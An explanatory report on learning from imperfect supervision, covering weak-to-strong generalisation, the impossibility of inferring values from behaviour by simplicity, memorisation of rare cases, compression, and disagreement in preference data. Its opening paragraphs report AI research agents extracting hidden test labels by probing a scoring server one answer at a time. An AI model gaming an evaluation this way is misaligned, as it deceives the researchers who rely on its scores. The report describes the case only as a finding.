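The agents' best method also recovered most of the gap in mathematics (0.94) and about half in coding (0.47), according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when Wen and colleagues applied the method that models the supervisor's errors to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was only half a percentage point, within the margin of error.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but the agents had also developed the legitimate methods by repeatedly scoring them against an answer key. Burns and colleagues likewise checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, and they acknowledge that no such answers will exist for tasks that people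 can't evaluate.

For preferences, the answer key consists of human judgements, so it can contain the raters' systematic errors, just as the company's held-out labels can. A PGR of 1 on the chatbot dataset means only that the student did as well as one trained directly on people's ratings. These experiments can show that a student recovers the raters' judgements despite a small model's mistakes, but not that it corrects the raters' own mistakes about what people actually want.

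More unlabelled data wouldn't solve this. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical cases, supervisors' labels and resulting students, but a supervisor's labels help in one world and do harm in the other. Without correct labels, any procedure for judging whether the supervisor's labels help must be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. A few correct labels can be enough to decide between supervisors, because the number needed depends on how the candidate students differ, not on how many features they use. A researcher can look up the correct label for a science question, but the company may have only its reviewers to ask about a preference between replies on medicines.

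## Can a preference for simple explanations separate human errors from human values?

A company without an answer key could try to infer what its reviewers want from their behaviour. It would have to explain their judgements by both what they value and how well they act on it. Many explanations would fit, and an obvious way to choose is to take the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this method fails even for a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation.

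### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from someone's behaviour. Its methods usually assume that people maximise their reward apart from random error. But people are also overconfident, averse to losses and inconsistent over time, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, so it contains the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

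p(R) = π.

In one of their examples, a poker player with a full house must call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

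Suppose his hand is in fact the weaker one, so calling wins her the money. Score the outcome she wants as +1 and the other as −1. At least four pairs then explain why she called:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action | +1 (she wants the money) | −1 |
| Takes the worse action | −1 (she wants him to win) | +1 |
| Tries to take the better action but misjudges his hand | −1 (she wants him to win) | +1 |
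| Always calls | 0 | 0 |

Now an assistant who can see both hands plays the same hand for her. Under the first pair it should call, under the second and third it should fold, and under the last it doesn't matter. If the assistant calls and she wanted her opponent to win, it scores −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2, the largest possible. Folding risks the same loss. Tossing a coin to decide limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one.

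The trick in the last row works for any behaviour, because for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an existing theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives the assistant at least half the worst possible loss, as with the coin toss. They compare the result to Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

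Rewards are ambiguous even when the planner is known, but the ambiguity is less serious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with suitable discounting, we can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract the same bonus for leaving it without changing what a rational person does. The same behaviour is optimal under all these rewards in that environment, so choosing the wrong one does little harm there. In the poker example, by contrast, opposite actions are optimal under different compatible rewards.

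### Why the shortest pair need not be the true one

A preference for simple hypotheses is the usual way around a no-free-lunch result, a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, recalls having initially thought that it might help here too. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any policy π has three degenerate explanations:

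| Pair | What the planner does | What the reward function contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

To see why these pairs are short, start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R yields π. A few more lines of code can then wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, or in a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does. Therefore

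K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the wrapping code. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so a degenerate pair is never more than c bits longer than the best explanation available. The constant c doesn't grow with the complexity of the person.

A similar step reverses the person's values. Let −p be the planner that acts on any reward as p would act on its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Its length differs from that of (p, R) by at most c.

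Suppose the company's reviewers approve every reply under 100 words and reject every longer one. That rule took 8 bits in the earlier example, so if the wrapping code takes 5 bits, a degenerate pair takes 13. The reviewers might, more believably, want customers to understand their medicines but reject long replies because they have no time to read them. Stating what helps a customer understand a medicine surely takes more than 13 bits, so a learner that picks the shortest pair won't pick this explanation. If it picks the greedy pair, it concludes that reviewers want short replies for their own sake. A reward model that fits its labels closely makes much the same assumption, that reviewers want what they approve.

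Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that the true pair must specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular pair also contains information about whoever decided what counts. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

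### Bias is harder than noise

Armstrong argues that this wouldn't matter much if people were rational apart from random noise, because a learner needs only a few bits to allow for noise. But bias has structure, and given enough data the learner has to describe that structure somewhere.

In a simplified version of the social security experiment, people value a keyboard at $25 on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of $5. If they first hear a number s between 0 and 99, their average offer moves to ¾ × 25 + ¼ × s. If every s is equally likely, a learner that expects only random variation around $25 needs about 2.6 more bits to encode each offer than a learner that knows this formula. If the formula takes 50 bits to state, including it shortens the total description after about 20 offers.

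But the learner can put the formula in either the planner or the reward function. If the formula is in the planner, people want to pay $25 and the number misleads them. If it is in the reward function, a keyboard really is worth more to people who have just heard a high number. The two versions are about equally long and predict the same offers, so more data makes the learner more confident in the formula but doesn't help it determine which version is right. The exception condition had the same limitation for labels.

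How an assistant explains people's behavior determines what it would do for them. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks a lot of coffee. One theory is that they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. An assistant that accepts this theory helps them cut down. By similar reasoning, an assistant could conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since anyone who tried it would act as if they wanted it.

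Armstrong's rocket example in *Goal completion* shows how a learner that prefers simplicity interprets a single odd choice. A pilot wants to stop at a space station and can change speed by up to 2 units per turn. In 5 per cent of cases, the engine delivers one unit less than the pilot asked for. The learner has already inferred that the pilot wants to reach the station, dislikes wasting time and avoids accelerating by 2. It then sees the pilot brake by 1 twice, when braking by 2 once would have been enough. Either the pilot also dislikes braking by 2, or the pilot asked for 2, got 1, and had to brake again.

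If the pilot's first braking was a slip, it had a probability of 5 per cent and takes 4.3 bits to encode. If it was deliberate, it had a probability of 95 per cent and takes 0.07 bits. Suppose the additional preference takes 10 bits to state. The learner needs three such landings before it accepts that the pilot has this preference. Until then, it treats a preference that may be genuine as a slip.

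*Goal completion* suggests removing the penalty on complexity up to some reasonable size for human desires, so that the learner doesn't underestimate how complex they are. If that size is too large, the learner will label biases as preferences, and if it is too small, the learner will ignore genuine preferences. The post also looks for tests that distinguish biases from preferences directly. An overconfident pilot follows a plan that would suit a perfect engine and has to correct it late, while a pilot who chose the wrong action by accident tries to undo it on the next turn. If a pilot flies faster when Wagner is playing, the learner can offer to say in advance what music will play. A pilot who wanted to fly fast to Wagner would need this information for planning, but a pilot whom the music affected unconsciously wouldn't care about it.

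These are sensible tests, but they rely on assumptions about how people treat their own goals, for example that someone who undoes an action regrets it. The post acknowledges that a pilot might just like odd manoeuvres. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more of the pilot's flying could not rule this out.

### Objections to the complexity argument

In an online exchange with Armstrong, one critic objected that the theorems show only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, not that the true pair is longer than they are. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by combining the person's real goals with their real way of planning. A hard-coded planner would then have to contain that program plus a wrapper, so a search for the shortest pair would find the true one first.

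The critic also rejected the step from "contains more information" to "is longer". We can use the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. A list of actual events doesn't contain that information, yet the laws and initial state may be the shortest way to write the list. Armstrong answered that a program for the true pair has to produce both the person's behaviour and a catalogue of their biases. It must therefore be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless some short procedure derives the catalogue from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already uses the person's real goals and planning, it can provide the catalogue without being any longer.

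The critic is right that the proof has a gap here, but the alternative holds only if the shortest description of a human brain divides neatly into a goal and a method of pursuing it. That seems unlikely, and the critic didn't believe it either.

The gap also doesn't remove the problem of reversed values. Suppose each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, and the two minus signs add 2 bits. The true pair is then four times as probable as its negation. If these were the only two candidates, the expected reward would be 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R, and an assistant that maximised it would act as if it were certain of R. The negated pair doesn't change the assistant's behaviour as long as it is even slightly longer. But if the true pair is 2 bits longer, the expected reward is −0.6R and the assistant does the opposite of what the person wants. Which pair is longer may depend on the programming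 language.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language used to measure complexity. In a language designed for the purpose, the true pair could be written as the single character "0". They assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express the wrapping steps and the sign change briefly, as ordinary programming languages can. A stricter definition of complexity doesn't seem to settle which language to use. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* (2025) reviews attempts since 1965 to add requirements to the definition, and shows that a stronger requirement of universality often leaves the set of permitted complexity functions unchanged.

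Measures of simplicity other than program length might work better, since the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah notes in an introduction to Armstrong's post that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the simplicity penalties used in machine learning, though Shah expects those to be insufficient too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the hard-coded pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner also fails, because the hard-coded pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner.

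A more promising proposal changes which pairs count as explanations. It attributes a goal to someone only if the goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves it at least as well as that person does, counting computation as well as length. The greedy pair fails this test because its reward function contains the whole policy. The negated pair usually fails too, because a person who is good at getting R is terrible at getting −R, and some trivial policy would do better. The proposal rejects the premise that a planner can be any function, and in effect assumes that people are fairly competent. It doesn't obviously settle the keyboard case, where people are competent on either reading.

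The critic also complained that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so physicists can use either and never have to settle by experiment which is right. But an assistant that maximises the wrong reward function acts differently from one that maximises the right one. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences. A preference for simplicity helps with prediction, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute.

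### Which assumptions break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these beliefs from observation. They call them normative assumptions. People must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned how they planned while the researchers inferred what they wanted. In one version, the network started as a nearly perfect planner and then adapted to the observed behaviour. Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 86.4 per cent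 of the maximum. Without that starting point, the average was 2.6 per cent.

Yet the version without the starting point predicted behaviour better. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 per cent of their actions on new grids, while the version that started as a near-perfect planner predicted 63.6 per cent. The version without the starting point also had the same 2.6 per cent score for all 12 kinds of simulated person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on anyone's behaviour, as with a hard-coded planner. Training penalised large network weights, which is a rough preference for simplicity, but this didn't prevent the failure.

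The results also bear on a dispute in the comments under Armstrong's post about how many assumptions a learner needs. One commenter argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. In the commenter's example, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, instead of stabbing themselves, has already given good evidence against the negated reward. Armstrong replied that excluding any one reward function is easy, but that very many wrong ones are simpler than the true one, and excluding them all amounts to writing out the true one by hand.

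In the grid experiments, a learner that made the rough assumption that everyone plans perfectly, and didn't try to learn their biases, scored 67.0 per cent. Learning the biases added another 19 points. This supports the commenter on gross errors. But the simulated people only wanted to reach certain squares, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a learner can distinguish a subtle bias from a subtle preference.

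A stronger assumption about the planner lets a learner infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is best for them and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. If the learner also assumes that people choose better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula, it can estimate the whole reward function. That formula may be wrong, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that inference based on it is robust to many kinds of error, whereas inference that assumes perfect rationality is robust to none.

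Another response is to reject the premise that the learner can observe only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the poker player's decision procedure as computer code. If the code estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when those chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from her opponent's behaviour and calls when her chances are bad, she wants him to win. This only works if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is that, and quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

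Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the impossibility result but reject the premise that the learner has only behaviour to learn from. They collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards are known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour, with no model of the planner. They prove that, with enough data, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided people behave the same way in the new tasks as in the training tasks.

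The company could try asking reviewers to judge replies by a goal that it sets, such as whether a reply lists every serious side effect. It could then measure their errors against that goal and correct for the same errors when they judge by their own preferences. The correction would be right only if reviewers make the same errors in both cases, and the company can't tell from their labels alone whether they do.

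## What does a model lose on rare cases when it is kept simple?

If the company's model disregards its few labels about medicines, the damage depends on how often customers ask about medicines later. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculates the total damage when a dataset contains many such small groups. His theory is meant to explain why neural networks often fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels, wrong ones included, while getting only 50 to 80 per cent of new cases right. Feldman shows that the best possible accuracy on new cases can require such close fitting, which textbook theory treats as a fault.

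### One example doesn't show how common its group is

Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background, and customers' questions divide by topic. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so any dataset contains exactly one example from many of them. Feldman calls these examples singletons.

In a dataset of n examples, a singleton's label is worth learning if its subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of all cases, because similar cases will come up again. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell which kind of subpopulation a singleton came from, because it sees only one example either way.

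Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled replies. Half of all questions fall on 500 topics that each account for one question in a thousand, and the other half on 500,000 topics that each account for one in a million. On average, 184 of the more common topics and about 500 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. Each of these singletons has a 27 per cent chance of being one of the more common topics. If the learner ignores all 684 and guesses between two equally likely labels, its error rate rises by 9.2 percentage points. Ignoring only the 500 rarer ones would add just 0.025 points, but the learner can't tell which they are.

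### The price of an unfitted singleton

Feldman's main theorem implies that

expected error ≥ optimum + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the learner gets wrong).

The optimum is the lowest expected error that any learning algorithm could achieve from the same number of examples. The MDL guarantees discussed earlier instead compare a learner with the best rule available to it.

The price τ₁ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a subpopulation seen exactly once. If α is a subpopulation's share of the data, then

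τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where E averages over the possible shares. A subpopulation with share α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so the formula is an average of α that gives more weight to the shares most likely to produce a singleton. In the example with 1,000 replies, τ₁ is 0.27/n.

Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a share proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Each singleton that the learner doesn't fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of singletons gets nine in ten wrong. Its error is then about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the optimum of about 15 per cent.

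The result depends on the tail including subpopulations with shares near 1/n. Without them, nearly all the singletons come from groups so rare that ignoring them barely reduces accuracy.

### Memorisation

Fitting a singleton usually means memorising it, which Feldman defines by comparing training with and without the example:

memorisation = P(model gives the label after training on all the data) − P(model gives the label after training on all the data except this example).

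If a model gives an example's label 95 per cent of the time when trained with that example and 15 per cent of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.8. The average score over a training set is, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new cases.

Memorising a label helps only if it changes predictions about similar cases, and Alice's list of corrections doesn't change them. For realistic data, Feldman therefore adds the condition that a model's prediction for an example must tend to carry over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. A method that copies the label of the most similar training example meets this condition if the members of each subpopulation are very similar. Feldman argues that neural networks probably meet it too.

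### When the label may be wrong

When labels are noisy, the theorem multiplies the expected error added by each unfitted singleton by a margin, which is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Memorising the label lowers expected error as long as this margin is positive.

With ten labels, the margin can be positive even when the data are very noisy. If random labels replace half of the originals, an observed label is right 55 per cent of the time and each alternative 5 per cent. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, the learner should memorise every singleton, even though 45 per cent of their labels are wrong.

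When there are two possible labels, memorising the observed one helps if it is more likely right than wrong, and does harm if it is more likely wrong. Other examples from the same subpopulation can show that a label is wrong, but for a singleton, the only example from its subpopulation, the learner can judge the label only by its general rules. Suppose the length rule is wrong about a share p of topics, reviewers err 10 per cent of the time, and a single label contradicts the rule. The odds that the label is right are 0.9p to 0.1(1 − p), so it is more likely right than wrong only if p is above 0.1, meaning that exceptions to the rule are more common than reviewer errors.

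This agrees with the exception condition. An exception that takes 20 bits to state corresponds to a p of about one in a million, and if exceptions are really that rare, the learner is right to ignore a single label. But using a code that makes every exception long amounts to assuming that exceptions are rare. If rare topics often have answers that no general rule predicts, as in Feldman's model, that assumption is false and the learner will discount labels it should have believed.

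### Smaller groups pay more

A penalty on complexity limits how far a learner can memorise. Feldman calculates the cost of capping the memorisation score at ½, for a problem with ten labels, no noise and a Zipf distribution:

| Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest possible error | Minimum extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
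| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset combines two groups of people, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000, and each group's cases are equally varied. Under the same cap, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy. A group with more varied cases also loses about twice as much, even if it supplies as many examples as the other group. Feldman suggests regularising some groups less than others to even out the losses, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

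Differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result, also limits memorisation. Feldman cites privately trained image classifiers that reached 98 and 82.7 per cent accuracy on two standard datasets of digits, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent without the guarantee. In related experiments, private models failed mostly on atypical images and outliers.

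In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were characters from classes that appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and had memorised the one-off characters could handle new sums that contained two of them. With a large penalty on the size of the weights, a familiar way to keep a model simple, networks didn't memorise the characters and did much worse on these sums.

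Memorised mistakes can also add up. Zhou and colleagues prove that a linear model's error on a new case that combines t rare features, each seen once in training, can grow in proportion to t times the variance of the label noise. A reply that touches on three rare topics could therefore be affected by three separate labelling errors.

### What pruning removes from image classifiers

Engineers often shrink neural networks to save memory. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Both shorten the network's description, so researchers have used them to study what simpler models lose.

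But compressing a finished network differs from learning with a preference for simplicity. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses may never adopt an exception, while a finished network may already have learned it. Whether the exception then survives compression depends on how the weights store it. A developer can also compare the network before and after compression, but if a learner never adopted the exception, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

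In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adapt, and quantised other networks after training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but accuracy in 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The most aggressive quantisation had this effect in only 119 classes.

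The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and picked out the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. Unpruned networks also found them hard, with an accuracy of 39.8 per cent. To see what was unusual about such images, 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 affected and unaffected ones:

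| Feature of the image | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Requires telling apart similar classes, such as two kinds of crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |

Pruning therefore changed the answers on both difficult cases and mislabelled ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms predictions on infrequent cases. The study of people's judgements supports this only indirectly, because it measured whether images were difficult or ambiguous, not how rare they were.

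A later study measured rarity directly. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training data, and other blond people 14 per cent. Pruning 95 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but the errors changed in different ways for men and for everyone else:

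| Error | Men, unpruned | Men, relative change | Others, unpruned | Others, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls other hair blond | 0.93% | +49.5% | 4.12% | +6.3% |
| Misses blond hair | 62.65% | +8.4% | 19.09% | +40.3% |
| All errors | 2.37% | +24.5% | 7.15% | +24.7% |

The paper emphasises the first row as evidence that pruning harms under-represented groups. But blond men are the rare case here, and the network fails on them when it misses their blond hair. In relative terms, pruning increased these misses much less for men than for others, partly because the unpruned networks already missed 63 per cent of blond men.

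Counting correct answers instead of errors reverses the comparison. The share of blond men that the networks recognised fell from 37.4 to 32.1 per cent, a loss of about a seventh, while the share for other blond people fell from 80.9 to 73.2 per cent, a loss of about a tenth. The total number of errors rose by almost the same proportion in both groups. The results for age are clearer, with errors rising by 36 per cent for older people and 21 per cent for younger ones. So pruning affected groups differently, but whether it affected the rarest case most depends on the measure.

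### Compressed language models

Studies of language models disagree about whether compression harms rare cases most. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned two older types of language model and found that the texts affected by pruning came from both common and rare classes. These texts tended to be longer and more complex, and were concentrated among the examples with the most influence on training, measured by the distance between the model's prediction and the label. A wrong label can also produce a large distance, so this measure doesn't show how many of the examples were worth keeping.

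In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found that compressed models lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. With one family of pruning methods, the share of original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than overall. The models still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately, because their accuracy on those questions had been about 30 points higher before compression. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

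One possible explanation is that a model of this size can answer few obscure questions to begin with, and those few may be the ones it has stored most securely or can guess from the wording. If so, we can infer little from retention about the rare facts the model never learned, which are the ones a preference for simplicity would exclude.

Small models lose more of their rare knowledge than their common knowledge when they are severely compressed. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested how well compressed models define 429 rare English words. When compressed from the usual 16 bits per weight to about 2.6, models with under 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions. In six of the seven models this small, the loss was greater for the rarer words. Models above about 3 billion parameters mostly kept their definitions. Within one family, the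 loss was 67 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters and 4 per cent at 7 billion.

The two results from 2026 needn't conflict. Singh and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues measured the popularity of subjects, not the frequency of words, and used models in the size range where definitions also survived. Singh and colleagues' results fit the finding of Gu and colleagues that a model without enough capacity uses what it has for whatever reduces the loss most. A developer could easily miss the damage. One small model defined "dirge" correctly before compression and failed to recognise it as a word afterwards, but still used it in fluent sentences, such as one about taking a dirge through Europe.

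Frequency may not be the main factor in what compression removes. *UniComp* (2026) reports that one pruned 8-billion-parameter model kept 84 per cent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. A model can also retain a rare answer in its weights but never output it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common methods of generating text exclude the least probable words, which often include the correct rare answer.

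### Telling rare cases from mistakes

A learner could avoid much of this loss if it could memorise the rare cases and ignore the mistakes, but the memorisation score doesn't separate the two. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that mislabelled examples also score highly, because a model wouldn't predict their labels without being trained on them. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang found correctly labelled oddities mixed with outliers and labelling errors among the most memorised images in several datasets. Removing the memorised images from training still lowered accuracy significantly.

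D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate the two kinds of example by giving the model more to learn from. They built image datasets in which 20 per cent of the examples were atypical and another 20 per cent had random labels, then tracked the probability the network gave each example's label during training. Without further intervention, the network gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both kinds, and the overlap grew as training went on.

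The researchers then added altered copies of the images, flipped or cropped at random. The network became more confident about the atypical examples but stayed unsure about the mislabelled ones until late in training, when it began to memorise those too. Altering only the fifth of images about which the network was least sure separated the two groups best, and the separation lasted throughout training. The researchers show this in plots but don't report how many examples a threshold would misclassify. On the dataset with 100 classes, altering every image gave more accurate networks.

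The method probably works because a mislabelled picture of a horse has many correctly labelled horses around it. Each altered copy still looks like a horse, so the other examples contradict its label. In Feldman's terms, this is the easy case, where the rest of the subpopulation reveals the right label. A mislabelled singleton has no neighbours to correct it, and its altered copies repeat the wrong label.

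Systematic errors are harder still, and D'souza and colleagues tested only random ones. If the company paraphrased its long replies about medicines and kept the labels, the model would learn the exception sooner whether the reviewers had judged the replies correctly or been fooled by them, because the copies add labels but no new judgement.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Nicholas Carlini and others to treat an example as rare but valid if separately trained models give the same answer for it and small deliberate changes to the input don't alter that answer. This should help with random errors, but models trained on the same systematic error can also give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues warn that much existing work treats atypical and mislabelled examples as one category, so methods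 meant to suppress noise also discard valid rare cases.

The company could instead collect new information, depending on what it is unsure of. Its records of customers' questions show how common a topic is without any labels, which would settle the uncertainty behind Feldman's theorem. To find out whether a surprising label was a random error, it needs new labels on similar replies. At a noise rate of 0.1, seven labels that all agree are enough to establish the 20-bit exception. But those seven labels will also agree if the reviewers all share a misconception about medicines, and the company would then have to ask someone who doesn't share it.

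## Are unusual human preferences lost when models learn from pooled comparisons?

So far this report has treated the company's reviewers as a single supervisor with one set of preferences. Real feedback comes from many people, and developers usually pool it before fitting a reward model, leaving out who gave which label. If one reviewer in ten always prefers long replies about medicines, one label in ten in the model's dataset contradicts the rest. Whether the model should ignore those labels depends on how much of the disagreement in such data is error, and researchers' estimates differ widely.

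### How much of the disagreement is error?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the highest estimates. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48 per cent in another human-labelled dataset, but 1 to 6 per cent in the other three.

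Cleanlab flags labels that a model can't predict, so it would flag a rare but genuine preference for the same reason as a misclick, and the 39 per cent is therefore not a count of mistakes. The figure also counts single answers rather than comparisons. An answer can win its comparison just because the other one was worse, and a model given only that answer may predict that it lost, even though the reviewer chose correctly.

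The figure is also hard to reconcile with how often people disagree. If every label had a 39 per cent chance of being a random error, two people judging the same comparison would disagree about 48 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of 37 per cent for HH-RLHF. Assuming all comparisons are equally hard, that implies an error rate of about 25 per cent, even if error explains all the disagreement.

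Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how many labels to discard. Their method compares each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and discards the labels that fit worst. Suppose 61 of 100 reviewers approve a certain kind of reply and 39 reject it. A method that discards the worst-fitting 39 per cent could leave only the approvals in the dataset.

To test the method, the researchers randomly reversed 20 per cent of the labels in the three datasets with few flags, then trained reward models. On a dataset of safety ratings, the mean squared error was 0.057 with the method, compared with 0.089 with ordinary training. This is good evidence that the method removes random errors, but the researchers didn't add a consistent minority preference to see whether it would survive. They say the method relies on correct labels agreeing with similar examples more than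 wrong labels do, and a minority's labels break that assumption even when they are sincere.

Having several people judge each comparison gives a more direct measure of disagreement, but it doesn't reveal the cause either. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Two opposite explanations fit these figures:

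| Explanation | Agreement between two experts | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison has a right answer, and each expert misses it at random 17% of the time | 71% | 57% |
| Nobody makes mistakes, but experts as a whole are evenly split on 57% of comparisons | 71% | 57% |

With two options and three judges, the first column determines the second, so the pattern of votes can't favour either explanation. However, the experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life, which suggests that taste accounts for part of the disagreement.

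### Disagreement without mistakes

Some researchers treat disagreement as information to keep. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable, without having to choose between them. The paper's example of a question with two valid answers is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

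For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. One of the three answer positions won on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

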